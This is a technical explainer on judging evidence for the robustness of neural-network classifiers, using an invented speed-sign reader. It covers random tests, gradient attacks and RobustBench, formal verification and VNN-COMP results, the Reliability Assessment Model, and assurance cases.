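An acceptance criterion is useful only if the measured result rests on the right kind of evidence. Suppose a sign classifier keeps reading an image of a 50 speed-limit sign correctly. If testers changed the image at random 10,000 times, failures around it are probably rare. If they attacked it and the attack failed, a better attack might still succeed. A sound proof would rule out any change up to a certain size that alters the label.

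### Tests and field trials

Testing a network on randomly perturbed images estimates its failure rate for the distribution that the testers sampled. A network that passes may still fail on other images, and a single failure doesn't refute a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

The usual weakness is that conditions in the test are distributed differently from those on the road. Suppose the testers choose fog densities evenly between zero and D, and the classifier fails only in the thickest tenth of that range, where it misreads 0.8% of signs. Its failure rate in the test is 0.08%, within the limit of 0.1%. If half of the foggy images on the road come from that thickest tenth, the failure rate in fog on the road is 0.4%, four times the limit. However, if no condition is more than five times as common on the road as in the test, the failure rate on the road is at most five times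 the rate in the test.

A field trial can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as when a sign reader mistook a brake light for a sign in heavy rain. Such a failure is strong evidence because the developer cannot object that the image was unrealistic. But rare conditions take a long time to turn up. If a condition affects 1 in 100,000 signs and a car passes 20,000 signs a year, fifteen cars together would meet it only three times a year on average.

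Someone also has to notice the failure. The developer could compare the car's readings with a digital map, but would miss any mistake that also appears in the map. A trial without failures is evidence of a low failure rate only for the roads, seasons and cars tested, and only if the developer could reliably spot mistakes.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack searches for a change that makes the network fail. Most attacks on images use the gradient, which shows how the network's error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The attacking program repeats the step

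*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + η sign(∇Loss(*x*ₜ, *y*))),

where *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is the correct label, Loss measures the network's error and η is the step size. Each pixel moves in the direction that increases the error, and Π brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

If an attack succeeds, anyone can check the result by running the network on the altered image. Each success lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fails, either the network is robust around the original image or the attack was too weak.

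Some networks defeat gradient attacks without being robust, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the sign classifier first rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose a direction. A slightly larger change, enough to push some pixels to the next level, might still fool the classifier.

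One way to detect a faulty attack is to let it change every pixel without limit. It should then always succeed, because it could replace the whole image with one from another class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that one such attack still left a network 16% "robust", which could only result from a fault in the attack.

Weak attacks misled researchers for years. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes four methods from 2019 and 2020 that keep less than 2% accuracy under a standard attack, hardly better than an undefended network. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

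The standard attack is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth tries random changes, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The suite has no settings to tune, so the developers of a defence can't weaken it by choosing bad settings.

But a fixed suite cannot adapt to a new defence. An adaptive attack is one that testers design for a particular network. RobustBench explains that it did not make such attacks its standard because they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. It accepts them as additions, and they have sometimes changed the results considerably:

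- *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a filtering step to the network at the top of the leaderboard and claims to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. A gradient attack that replaces the new step with a smoother approximation brought this down to 73.10%, slightly below the original network.
- A defence based on differential equations kept 71.28% under AutoAttack. When testers added images altered to fool the network it was built on, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%.
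- A network that passes on only the strongest signals in each layer fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly because testers ran existing attacks again from more starting points.

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes another case. Developers claimed that their network had beaten the leaderboard, but a second team used adaptive attacks to show that it was still very vulnerable.

### The state of RobustBench

In April 2026, the leading network on the CIFAR-10 ranking correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered photographs and 73.71% under attack. The best score under attack in late 2020 was 65.87%, and an influential defence from 2018 scores 44.04%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same leader in June.

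The ranking may be missing newer work, so it doesn't necessarily show that progress has stopped. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust networks in it, all published between 2018 and 2024.

Recent re-evaluations cast more doubt on the testing method than on which defence ranks first. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case. The paper builds suites of attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network, which gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size instead of just one. For changes measured by their overall (Euclidean) size, its suite did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. For the kind of change used in the main RobustBench ranking, it did so on 10 of 13. AutoAttack did better on the rest, so a careful tester would run both.

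Scionis and colleagues also found that defences' rankings depend heavily on the perturbation size. When they varied the size of the overall change to CIFAR-10 images, 17 defences moved by at least five places. A developer choosing a network from the leaderboard should therefore check that the perturbation size used in its tests is relevant to the product.

Neither of these rankings covers attacks that change a few pixels completely, which are closer to a sticker on a sign. Among these attacks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that two left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as a stronger suite did. If the stronger suite left 10% of the images unbroken, a tester using one of the weaker attacks could report that 18% to 58% were unbroken.

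Even a strong attack can fail because of how testers use it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unverified attack code, mismatched networks and unequal computing budgets among the causes of misleading results. A report of a failed attack should therefore name the attack, its code version and its computing budget, and show that the same set-up can break a network known to be weak.

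### How a verifier reaches a proof

Formal verification considers all the images in a set at once. A small invented network shows how. It has one input, *x*, which stands for a change in brightness from −1 to 1, and two neurons that use the function ReLU(*a*) = max(0, *a*), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + 1)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5

The output *y* is the margin by which "50" beats "80", so the label stays correct as long as *y* is above zero. The simplest kind of verifier passes a range of values through the network, one step at a time:

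1. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *x* + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does *h*₁.
2. ReLU turns the negative values of *x* into zero, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible *y* combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The highest is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The range for *y* includes negative values, so the verifier cannot prove that the label stays the same. But no input produces −0.5, because that would require *h*₁ to be 0, which happens only at *x* = −1, and *h*₂ to be 1, which happens only at *x* = 1. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent although they share an input. The true value of *y* rises from 0.5 at *x* = −1 to 1.5 at *x* = 0 and then stays there. In a deep network, each layer starts with ranges that are already too wide, so the excess tends to grow.

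Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For *x* between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is between 0 and 1 and *h*₂ is 0, so *y* is at least 0.5. For *x* between 0 and 1, *h*₁ is at least 1 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *y* is again at least 0.5, which proves the property for the whole range.

A verifier can also keep track of how each neuron depends on *x*. Over this range, *h*₁ is exactly *x* + 1, and *h*₂ never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2. Therefore

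*y* ≥ (*x* + 1) − (*x* + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (*x* + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5,

which proves the property without a split.

Both the plain ranges and the straight-line bounds are forms of abstract interpretation, in which the verifier replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains all of them. If the whole shape is on the safe side, the property holds. If part of it is not, the network may be unsafe or the shape may be too large.

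A solver works with the exact network instead. It treats each neuron as either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input) and looks for an input that makes *y* zero or less. In the small network, *h*₁ is on except at a single point, where both rules give zero, so only *h*₂ needs two cases. If *h*₂ is off, *y* = *x* + 1.5, which is zero or less only when *x* is at most −1.5, outside the range. If *h*₂ is on, *y* = 1.5. Neither case contains a failure, so the property holds.

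With enough time and exact arithmetic, a solver can always reach an answer for a ReLU network of this kind. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Leading tools therefore combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound, which calculates bounds, splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeats.

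If the 0.5 in the small network were −0.2, the tool would find a counterexample instead of a proof, because *x* = −1 would give a margin of −0.2. If time or memory runs out before the tool finds either, the property stays undecided.

### How much can verifiers decide?

The best public evidence on verification tools comes from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The main track that year had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit averaging about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters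 to about 138 million.

These are the results of the four highest-ranked tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one that runs a gradient attack and then tries to calculate bounds without splitting:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
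| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The extra techniques in the best tools therefore help mostly with proving that a network is safe.

An assessor with a new network shouldn't expect the winner's 94% chance of an answer, because the competitors vote on which problems go into the main track and some of the problems are artificial. Almost a third of all the problems come from a single benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. The winner solved all of those and 91% of the rest. It solved only 63% of a set of 60 problems chosen to include many hard cases, even though the networks in that set were trained to be easy to verify.

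A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a few pixels. Only two tools succeeded on a network with 275 parameters that checks the stability of a controller.

Traffic sign classifiers were among the hardest to assess. One benchmark tested whether three of them, with weights restricted almost entirely to −1 and 1, would each keep its label on three images at five perturbation sizes. No tool proved any of these 45 properties. The winner found counterexamples to 36, Vibecheck to 22 and PyRAT to one. PyRAT alone would have left 44 properties undecided, at least 35 of which were false.

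A correct proof can also be of little use because it covers too small a set of images. Another benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects tolerates camera movement, and the winner proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a camera on a moving car vibrates far more.

### Can the proof itself be wrong?

A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026. An unfinished tool called Agate was penalized for 955 answers, but most of these were probably correct claims of a violation that lacked a valid counterexample, since on many benchmarks the number of penalties almost exactly matches the number of false properties.

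The other seven tools gave 180 wrong answers between them. Wrong answers are hard to count because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the counterexample produces it when they run the network. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample.

For vision transformer networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images with findable counterexamples. Relying on ACT's 77 extra proofs would be risky without an independent check.

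Some benchmarks test the verifiers directly. One of them, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. The winner found 45, and SuperSimple, which relies on such an attack, found none. A tester using only that attack would have seen no failures on these 45 problems.

An assessor can reduce the risk by using two verifiers that share as little code as possible. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple use the same library to calculate bounds, so an error in that library could affect both. The assessor can also attack the images that a verifier has marked as proved, because one successful attack would expose a false proof. Researchers are working on verifiers that write out each proof for a separate, simpler program to check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

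The same caution applies to Vibecheck. Its developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second in the competition with no wrong answers. That result is encouraging, but the competition tests verifiers only on a sample of problems, so it cannot prove that their code is correct.

A proof that is correct in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because computers round their calculations. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer does the addition first, but 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. Two programs that do the same operations in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network on the same image.

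Suppose a verifier correctly proves that the sign classifier's margin never falls below 0.00002 in exact arithmetic, but rounding on the car's computer can shift it by 0.00005. The computed margin could then be −0.00003, and the car would display the wrong speed limit despite the proof. The developer could ask for a proof that the margin stays above 0.00005, but would first need to establish that rounding can never shift it by more than that. The verifier's own calculations may also round, so its bounds need a similar allowance.

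Ladner and colleagues report that in earlier years of the competition, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the counterexample's input had to lie within the set, with no tolerance. If the network's output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge this is a compromise, because their reference program also rounds and cannot settle cases very close to the boundary.

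### Combining attacks and proofs

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a verifier gives a lower bound, so together they bracket the true value. Suppose testers run both on 1,000 images of signs at a fixed perturbation size. The verifier proves that the classifier is correct under every permitted change for 450 images. The attack breaks 380, including any that the classifier misreads without a change. The remaining 170 are undecided. Robust accuracy is therefore between 450 / 1,000, or 45%, if all the undecided images can be broken, and (450 + 170) / 1,000, or 62%, if none can.

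A developer might report a robust accuracy of 62% using only the attack, or 45% using only the verifier. The classifier meets a requirement of 40% on these images and fails one of 65%. If the requirement is 55%, the testers can't decide yet. Giving the verifier more time or trying a stronger attack can narrow the range but not widen it. The testers shouldn't assume that the undecided images would split in the same proportion as the others, because these are the images that neither tool could resolve.

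The bracket applies to these 1,000 images. To make a claim about the domain they came from, the testers must also allow for sampling error, which lowers the 45% to about 42% at 95% confidence.

In practice, the lower bound on robust accuracy from a proof and the upper bound from an attack can be very close. RobustBench lists one network with bounds of 32.24% and 32.64%. But its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%, because its developers trained it to be easy to verify.

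Brackets can also show that a comparison is still open. Ladner and colleagues give results for two networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 2 colour steps. The verifier proved 66.04% for the smaller network and left 6.58% undecided, so its robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, it proved 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided, a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The smaller network has the better guarantee, but the wider one could be more robust.

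At 8 colour steps, the size used in the RobustBench ranking, the smaller design had a proven robust accuracy of only 35.49%, with another 1.34% of images undecided. The leading network's 73.71% on the leaderboard is about twice as high, but it is only an upper bound. That network is probably much more robust than the one with the proofs, since so many attacks have failed against it. A buyer who needs a guarantee would still have to choose the network with the proofs and accept 57.19% accuracy on unaltered images.

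None of these figures measures how often a network fails in ordinary fog. The evidence has to match the claim:

| Claim | Sufficient evidence | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier can fail in fog | One misread foggy sign, reproduced on the named version | A high failure rate for a different version |
| It fails on at most 1 in 1,000 images from a stated distribution | Enough independent images from that distribution, with an upper confidence bound below the limit | Failed attacks, or proofs for a few images |
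| No change up to ε makes it misread this image | A proof from a sound verifier that allows for rounding | Any number of random tests or failed attacks |
| It withstands every change up to ε on at least 45% of 1,000 given images | Such proofs for 450 of them | An attack that breaks fewer than 550 |
| It withstands every change up to ε on at most 62% of those images | Successful attacks on 380 of them | A verifier that leaves 380 undecided |
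| It withstands a named attack with a stated budget on these images | Results of that attack, with evidence that the set-up works | Results of a weaker attack |
| Network A has higher robust accuracy than network B on the same images | A lower bound for A that is above the upper bound for B | A higher score for A under one attack |
| It has a low failure rate on the roads in a trial, including in conditions nobody listed | A large field trial on those roads with a dependable way of noticing mistakes | Tests or proofs that cover only the listed conditions |

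## How do results around single inputs add up to a claim about use?

Attacks, proofs and random perturbations mostly give results about the neighbourhood of one image at a time, but the claim about the invented sign classifier concerns its failure rate over all the images it will process in use. To estimate that rate from these results, an assessor has to know how often the images in use fall into each neighbourhood. Even constant failure in a neighbourhood does no harm if no image in use falls there, but a 1% failure rate on a common kind of sign makes the claim false.

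Dong and colleagues, who derived safety targets for an underwater robot from fault trees, also developed a method for this step, the Reliability Assessment Model. It estimates the probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ 1[*f* misclassifies *x*] Op(*x*) d*x*,

where 1[…] again counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and Op is the operational profile (the distribution of the inputs in use). λ is therefore a violation probability in which the input model describes actual use and a violation means a wrong answer, not just a changed one.

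### The four steps

Nobody can calculate this integral directly for a real network, so the model replaces it with a sum over many small regions of the input space.

1. The assessor cuts the input space into *m* small cells.
2. The assessor estimates Opᵢ, the share of use that falls in cell *i*. Dong and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each recorded input and adds the bumps up.
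3. The assessor estimates λᵢ, the probability that the network gets an input from cell *i* wrong. The simplest way is to draw random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers.
4. The assessor multiplies the two numbers for each cell and adds the products, λ ≈ Σᵢ Opᵢλᵢ, then combines the uncertainties of all the estimates into an upper confidence bound.

The third step needs the correct answer for every input drawn, but nobody has labelled those inputs. Dong and colleagues solve this with a property called r-separation, which means that any two inputs with different true labels are at least 2*r* apart. Two inputs in the same cell of radius less than *r* are less than 2*r* apart, so they must have the same true label. One labelled input therefore gives the correct answer for its whole cell.

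Whether road signs are *r*-separated depends on the domain. Uniform haze shrinks the difference between two images in proportion to its density. If every clear image of a 50 sign differs from every clear image of an 80 sign by at least 0.8 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, then *r* is 0.4 for these two classes. At a haze density of 0.9, the gap is 0.08 and *r* is at most 0.04. If the domain sets no limit on haze density, *r* falls to zero and no cell is small enough.

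The assessor must estimate *r* from data. The natural estimate is half the smallest distance between two differently labelled images, but this tends to be too high, because a larger dataset may contain a closer pair. In two of Dong and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the estimate was 0.0044 for a sparse dataset and 0.0020 for a dense one. If a cell turns out to contain data with two different labels, the model counts every input in it as a failure, which is suitably cautious.

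### An example with four cells

A real assessment has a huge number of cells, but four invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic for the sign classifier. (They are much too broad for all their images to share one true label.)

| Cell | Share of use | Failure probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, upright sign | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Light fog | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.00020 |
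| Light fog, tilted sign | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 |
| Thick fog, tilted sign | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00317 |

The classifier misreads about 3.2 signs in 1,000, more than three times the claimed limit. The plain average of the four failure probabilities is 0.0528, almost 17 times as high, because it counts thick fog as a quarter of all driving.

The last cell contributes 63% of the failures from 1% of the use. Halving its failure probability would lower the total by 0.001, whereas making the classifier perfect in clear air would lower it by only 0.00007. The total is also very sensitive to the share of use in that cell. If 4 percentage points of use move from the first cell to the last, for example because the manufacturer starts selling the car in a foggier region, the total rises to 0.0112 even though the network is unchanged.

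The fourth step has to allow for errors in both columns. For independent estimates, the variance of one product is

E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ],

where E is the estimate and V its variance. Suppose the standard errors in the last cell are 0.005 for the share of use and 0.05 for the failure probability, and the other cells' errors are negligible. The variance is then about 0.0000013 and its square root, the standard error of the total, is about 0.00115. Adding 1.96 standard errors gives a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.0054.

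### From a square to photographs

Dong and colleagues first tried the model on three artificial datasets of points in a square. Their published code trains random forests, which combine many decision trees, on these points, so the results do not concern neural networks. For the main example, they estimated *r* at 0.004013 and divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells. At 0.04 seconds per cell, evaluating robustness would take about 42 minutes.

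| Dataset | Error on test points | Plain average over cells | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

In the main example, the weighted estimate is 64% higher than the plain average. The classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square, which is also where most of the inputs fall. For the sparse dataset, use is spread more evenly and the two figures differ by only 3%.

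This approach cannot work on the pixels of a photograph, because even a small grey image of 784 pixels, with only two intervals per pixel, would have 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They compressed handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) into 8 numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs into 16, and estimated the operational profile in this smaller space. They then turned each compressed point back into a clean image and placed a neighbourhood around it, with a radius of 0.3 for the digits and 0.1 for the photographs. The radius for the photographs is about three times the size of the image changes used in the main RobustBench ranking.

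It would take too long to evaluate every neighbourhood, so they drew *k* of them at random and calculated a weighted average,

λ ≈ Σ *w*ᵢλᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the estimated weight of neighbourhood *i* in use. To find the rare failures they used adaptive multi-level splitting, the method that Webb and colleagues applied to violation probabilities. Each neighbourhood took 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, so 10,000 would take about 19 hours.

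For networks with ordinary training, the unweighted average failure probability was higher than the error on test images, which was 2.35% for the digits and 8.54% for the photographs. Weighting by use lowered the average considerably for the digits but had little effect for the photographs, where the weights were more even. Adversarial training lowered both the unweighted average and the weighted estimate, but it raised the test error on the photographs to 16.28%.

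MNIST and CIFAR-10 are benchmarks, so their "operational profile" describes only how someone put the dataset together. The underwater study is closer to real use: a simulated robot follows a route, inspects pipelines and power cables, and docks in a cage. It must recognise every asset on its list, avoid obstacles and keep a minimum distance from whatever it inspects. Dong and colleagues ran many simulated missions and applied the model to the images collected. They also tried their methods on a physical ground vehicle.

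Simulation lets a developer collect as many images as the model needs, but the resulting profile describes the simulator. If real water is murky more often than simulated water, the estimate can be as wrong as in the four-cell example, where moving 4 percentage points of use multiplied the failure rate by 3.5. A convincing test would be to predict the failure rate for a set of future missions and then count the failures.

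### Seven assumptions

The model depends on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues state openly:

- The true labels are r-separated, and the available data are good enough to estimate *r*.
- The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same true label.
- In every cell without data, the network is more accurate than random guessing.
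- Inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed.
- The estimates of all the failure probabilities and shares of use are independent.
- For images, the choice of which neighbourhoods to evaluate is the main source of uncertainty.

The second assumption often fails for training data. Developers usually collect roughly equal numbers of each class so that the network learns the rare ones too, but a car may pass a 50 sign fifty times as often as a 120 sign. An assessor would do better to estimate the profile from a separate record of use, such as images from a fleet of cars. This record can be unlabelled, because the second step uses only the inputs, but it has to be large enough to measure the rare cells. With 5,000 independent records, an estimated share of 1% has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so the thick-fog cell's contribution of 0.002 could be off by a quarter.

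### Why is the test error above the upper bound?

In the main example, the classifier got 1.80% of the test points wrong, while the assessment model estimated the classifier's failure probability at 0.4891%, with an upper bound of 0.4899%. If the test points represent use, both numbers estimate the same quantity. On a test set of reasonable size, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. With 1,000 test points, for example, the assessment model would predict about five errors, and the probability of 18 or more (1.80%) would be about 4 in a million.

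Dong and colleagues interpret a low average over the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. Robustness would explain why nearby points get the same answer, but not why the answer is correct more often than on the test points.

The most likely explanation is how the assessor treats empty cells. Even 10,000 data points could occupy at most 16% of the 62,500 cells. For an empty cell, the assessor runs the classifier on random inputs from that cell and takes its most common answer as correct. This procedure can detect only disagreement among the classifier's answers within the cell, so if the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout, the estimated failure probability is 0 when it should be 1.

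The assumption about random guessing is supposed to prevent this, and with two classes it does, because a classifier that is right more than half the time in a cell also wins the vote there. But the assumption takes for granted that the classifier has no large blind spots where nobody has collected data, and an assessment should be looking for those blind spots.

With more than two classes, the majority vote can be wrong even when the assumption holds. Suppose the sign classifier distinguishes seven speed limits, so that random guessing is right 14% of the time. In an empty cell where the correct label is "50", the classifier labels 60% of the inputs "80", 20% "50" and the rest something else. It beats random guessing, but "80" wins the vote, so the model records a failure probability of 40%, although the true figure is 80%.

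Another possible cause is that the evaluated inputs were easy. The three random forests made almost no mistakes on their training data (between 0.04% and 0.37%), so any cell labelled from a training point was probably easy. The same may be true of the adversarially trained image networks, whose average failure probability was also below their test error. A network that misreads the image at the centre of a neighbourhood usually misreads most of the images around it, so the evaluated neighbourhoods were probably around easier images than those in the test set. The autoencoder may explain this, because autoencoders tend to smooth away the odd details that make an image hard.

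An assessor could handle empty cells better by having people label some of them. Suppose empty cells make up 5% of the sign classifier's use. The assessor draws 300 of them at random, in proportion to their use, and people confirm the voted label every time. At 95% confidence, the vote is then wrong for at most about 1% of the use in empty cells, which adds no more than 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the failure probability. The lack of data in these cells would therefore take up to half of the failure probability that the claim allows. Some cells may contain only images that people cannot read, and the assessor would have to exclude those from the domain or count them as failures.

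The assessor should always run an ordinary test on labelled images from use alongside the model. If the test's lower confidence bound is above the model's upper bound, the assessor should not use the model's estimate.

### A discrepancy in the published bounds

The upper bounds for the artificial datasets have another problem. Dong and colleagues define the bound as

U = E[λ] + *z* √V[λ],

with *z* = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. The bounds in their results, however, match the estimate plus 1.96 times the printed variance, without the square root. For the main example, 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899, which is the published bound.

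| Dataset | Estimate | Printed variance | Printed bound | Bound with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | about 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | about 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | about 0.0080 |

The figures are the same in the preprint, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), and in the journal's accepted manuscript. Either the column headed "variance" contains standard errors, in which case the bounds follow the formula, or the variances are right and the bounds are too low.

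A rough calculation favours the first explanation. Suppose use were spread evenly over the 62,500 cells, and each cell's failure probability were as uncertain as a single coin toss, which has a variance of 1/4. These uncertainties would add 62,500 × (1/62,500)² × 1/4 = 0.000004 to the total variance, the same as the printed figure. The actual estimates should be far less uncertain, since each one averages many random inputs and most cells contain few failures. The calculation isn't conclusive, because uneven use and errors in the shares of use would add some variance, but running the published code could check it.

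The test error would also conflict with the larger bounds. It would be about twice the bound in the main example and five times the bound for the sparse data. The two would be about equal only for the dense data.

### Do the errors really cancel out?

If the printed bounds are right, the margin of error in the main example is less than 0.2% of the estimate. This is implausibly precise for a profile estimated from a limited number of points, and the independence assumption is probably responsible.

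Suppose 100 neighbouring cells each have a failure probability of 0.3 and a 0.0001 share of use, so together they contribute 0.003 to the total. The standard error of each share is 20% of its value. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the standard error of the contribution is 0.00006. But kernel density estimation uses the same data points for neighbouring cells, so their errors tend to have the same sign. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard error is 0.0006, ten times as large.

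The formula for images has a related weakness. It calculates the variance by dividing by *k* − 1, as if each of the *k* neighbourhoods mattered equally. Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 neighbourhoods with equal probability, and ten of them account for 90% of the total weight. The weighted average is then about as precise as an average of 12 equally weighted neighbourhoods, because

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ² ≈ 12.

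Dividing by 999 makes the standard error about nine times too small. This matters for the handwritten digits, where Dong and colleagues found the weights very uneven. Drawing neighbourhoods in proportion to their weight and taking a plain average would avoid the problem. The formula also omits errors in the profile and the failure probabilities, which the seventh assumption treats as negligible.

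### Fog is a thin line through a cell

The assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell may be the hardest to justify for a claim about weather. Uniform sampling changes every pixel independently, so almost every image it produces looks like the original with noise added. The cell also contains slightly foggier versions of the original, but they form a line through a space with thousands of dimensions, and random samples almost never fall near it. A classifier could misclassify every foggier version and still have an estimated failure probability close to zero.

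Dong and colleagues allow other distributions within a cell if there is evidence for them. For the sign classifier, an assessor could draw random fog densities and rotation angles instead of pixel noise. The cells would then be ranges of density and angle around each photograph, and there would be far fewer of them. But the assessor could no longer rely on r-separation for the label, and would have to check that the number on the sign stays readable throughout the range.

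Formal verification could replace random sampling in the third step. If a verifier proves that the network is correct everywhere in a cell, the failure probability is zero whatever the distribution within it. If the proven region is smaller than the cell, Dong and colleagues suggest using its share of the cell to make a cautious estimate. The failure probability must be the remaining share, although they write that it would be the proven share. For example, if a verifier proves 80% of the cell safe, the failure probability is at most 20%.

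For images, a partial proof barely lowers the bound on the failure probability. If the proof covers 99% of the cell's radius in each of the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, it covers only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 hundred-trillionths, of the cell's volume, so the bound is still practically 100%.

### When is the model worth the effort?

For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a developer who can collect about 3,000 independent labelled images from actual use may not need the model, because an ordinary test on those images with no failures would support the claim with fewer assumptions. Dong and colleagues also review two methods that choose which images to label, to estimate accuracy in use with less labelling. Neither uses evidence about robustness, but both rely on people, rather than the network's own votes, to label the chosen images.

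The model is more useful when the conditions of use change but the network does not. In the four-cell example, the developer could calculate the new failure rate of 0.0112 for the foggier region without running new tests, provided that the failure probabilities within the cells stayed the same. With ordinary testing, the developer would have to run new tests on images from that region, or at least reweight the old results.

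Dong and colleagues also propose using the model's estimate as a starting point for field tests. Some of them had previously developed a way to combine road-test results with prior knowledge about a self-driving car, and the model could supply that knowledge. In a simple version, the assessor treats the estimate of 0.00317 as if it came from 1,000 trials with 3.17 failures. If the classifier then misclassifies 3 of 2,000 signs on the road, the combined estimate is (3.17 + 3) / 3,000, or about 0.0021. If the assessor gives the model's estimate the weight of 10,000 trials instead, the result is about 0.0029. A low weight seems wise, given the doubts about the empty cells and the confidence bounds.

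Later research has improved individual parts of this calculation. The violation probabilities that Zhang and colleagues measured around single images are close to what the third step needs, but they averaged them without weighting the images by use. Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues address changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light, that can make a component less accurate after deployment, in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*. In the Reliability Assessment Model, such a change can alter both the shares of use and the failure probabilities within the cells, so a developer would need to check both.

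## How are the claim and its evidence set out for a reviewer?

At the end of an assessment, a developer may have test results, attack logs, proofs and an estimate of the failure rate in use. A reviewer who took no part in the work needs to know which of these supports which part of the claim. Developers show this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated context. If the claim concerns safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

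A claim is a statement that can be true or false, for example that the invented sign classifier misreads at most 1 in 1,000 images. The evidence is whatever the developer can hand over, such as a test report, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The context defines the terms, such as which version of the network is meant and what counts as "daylight". An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but does not support, for example that nobody will replace the camera.

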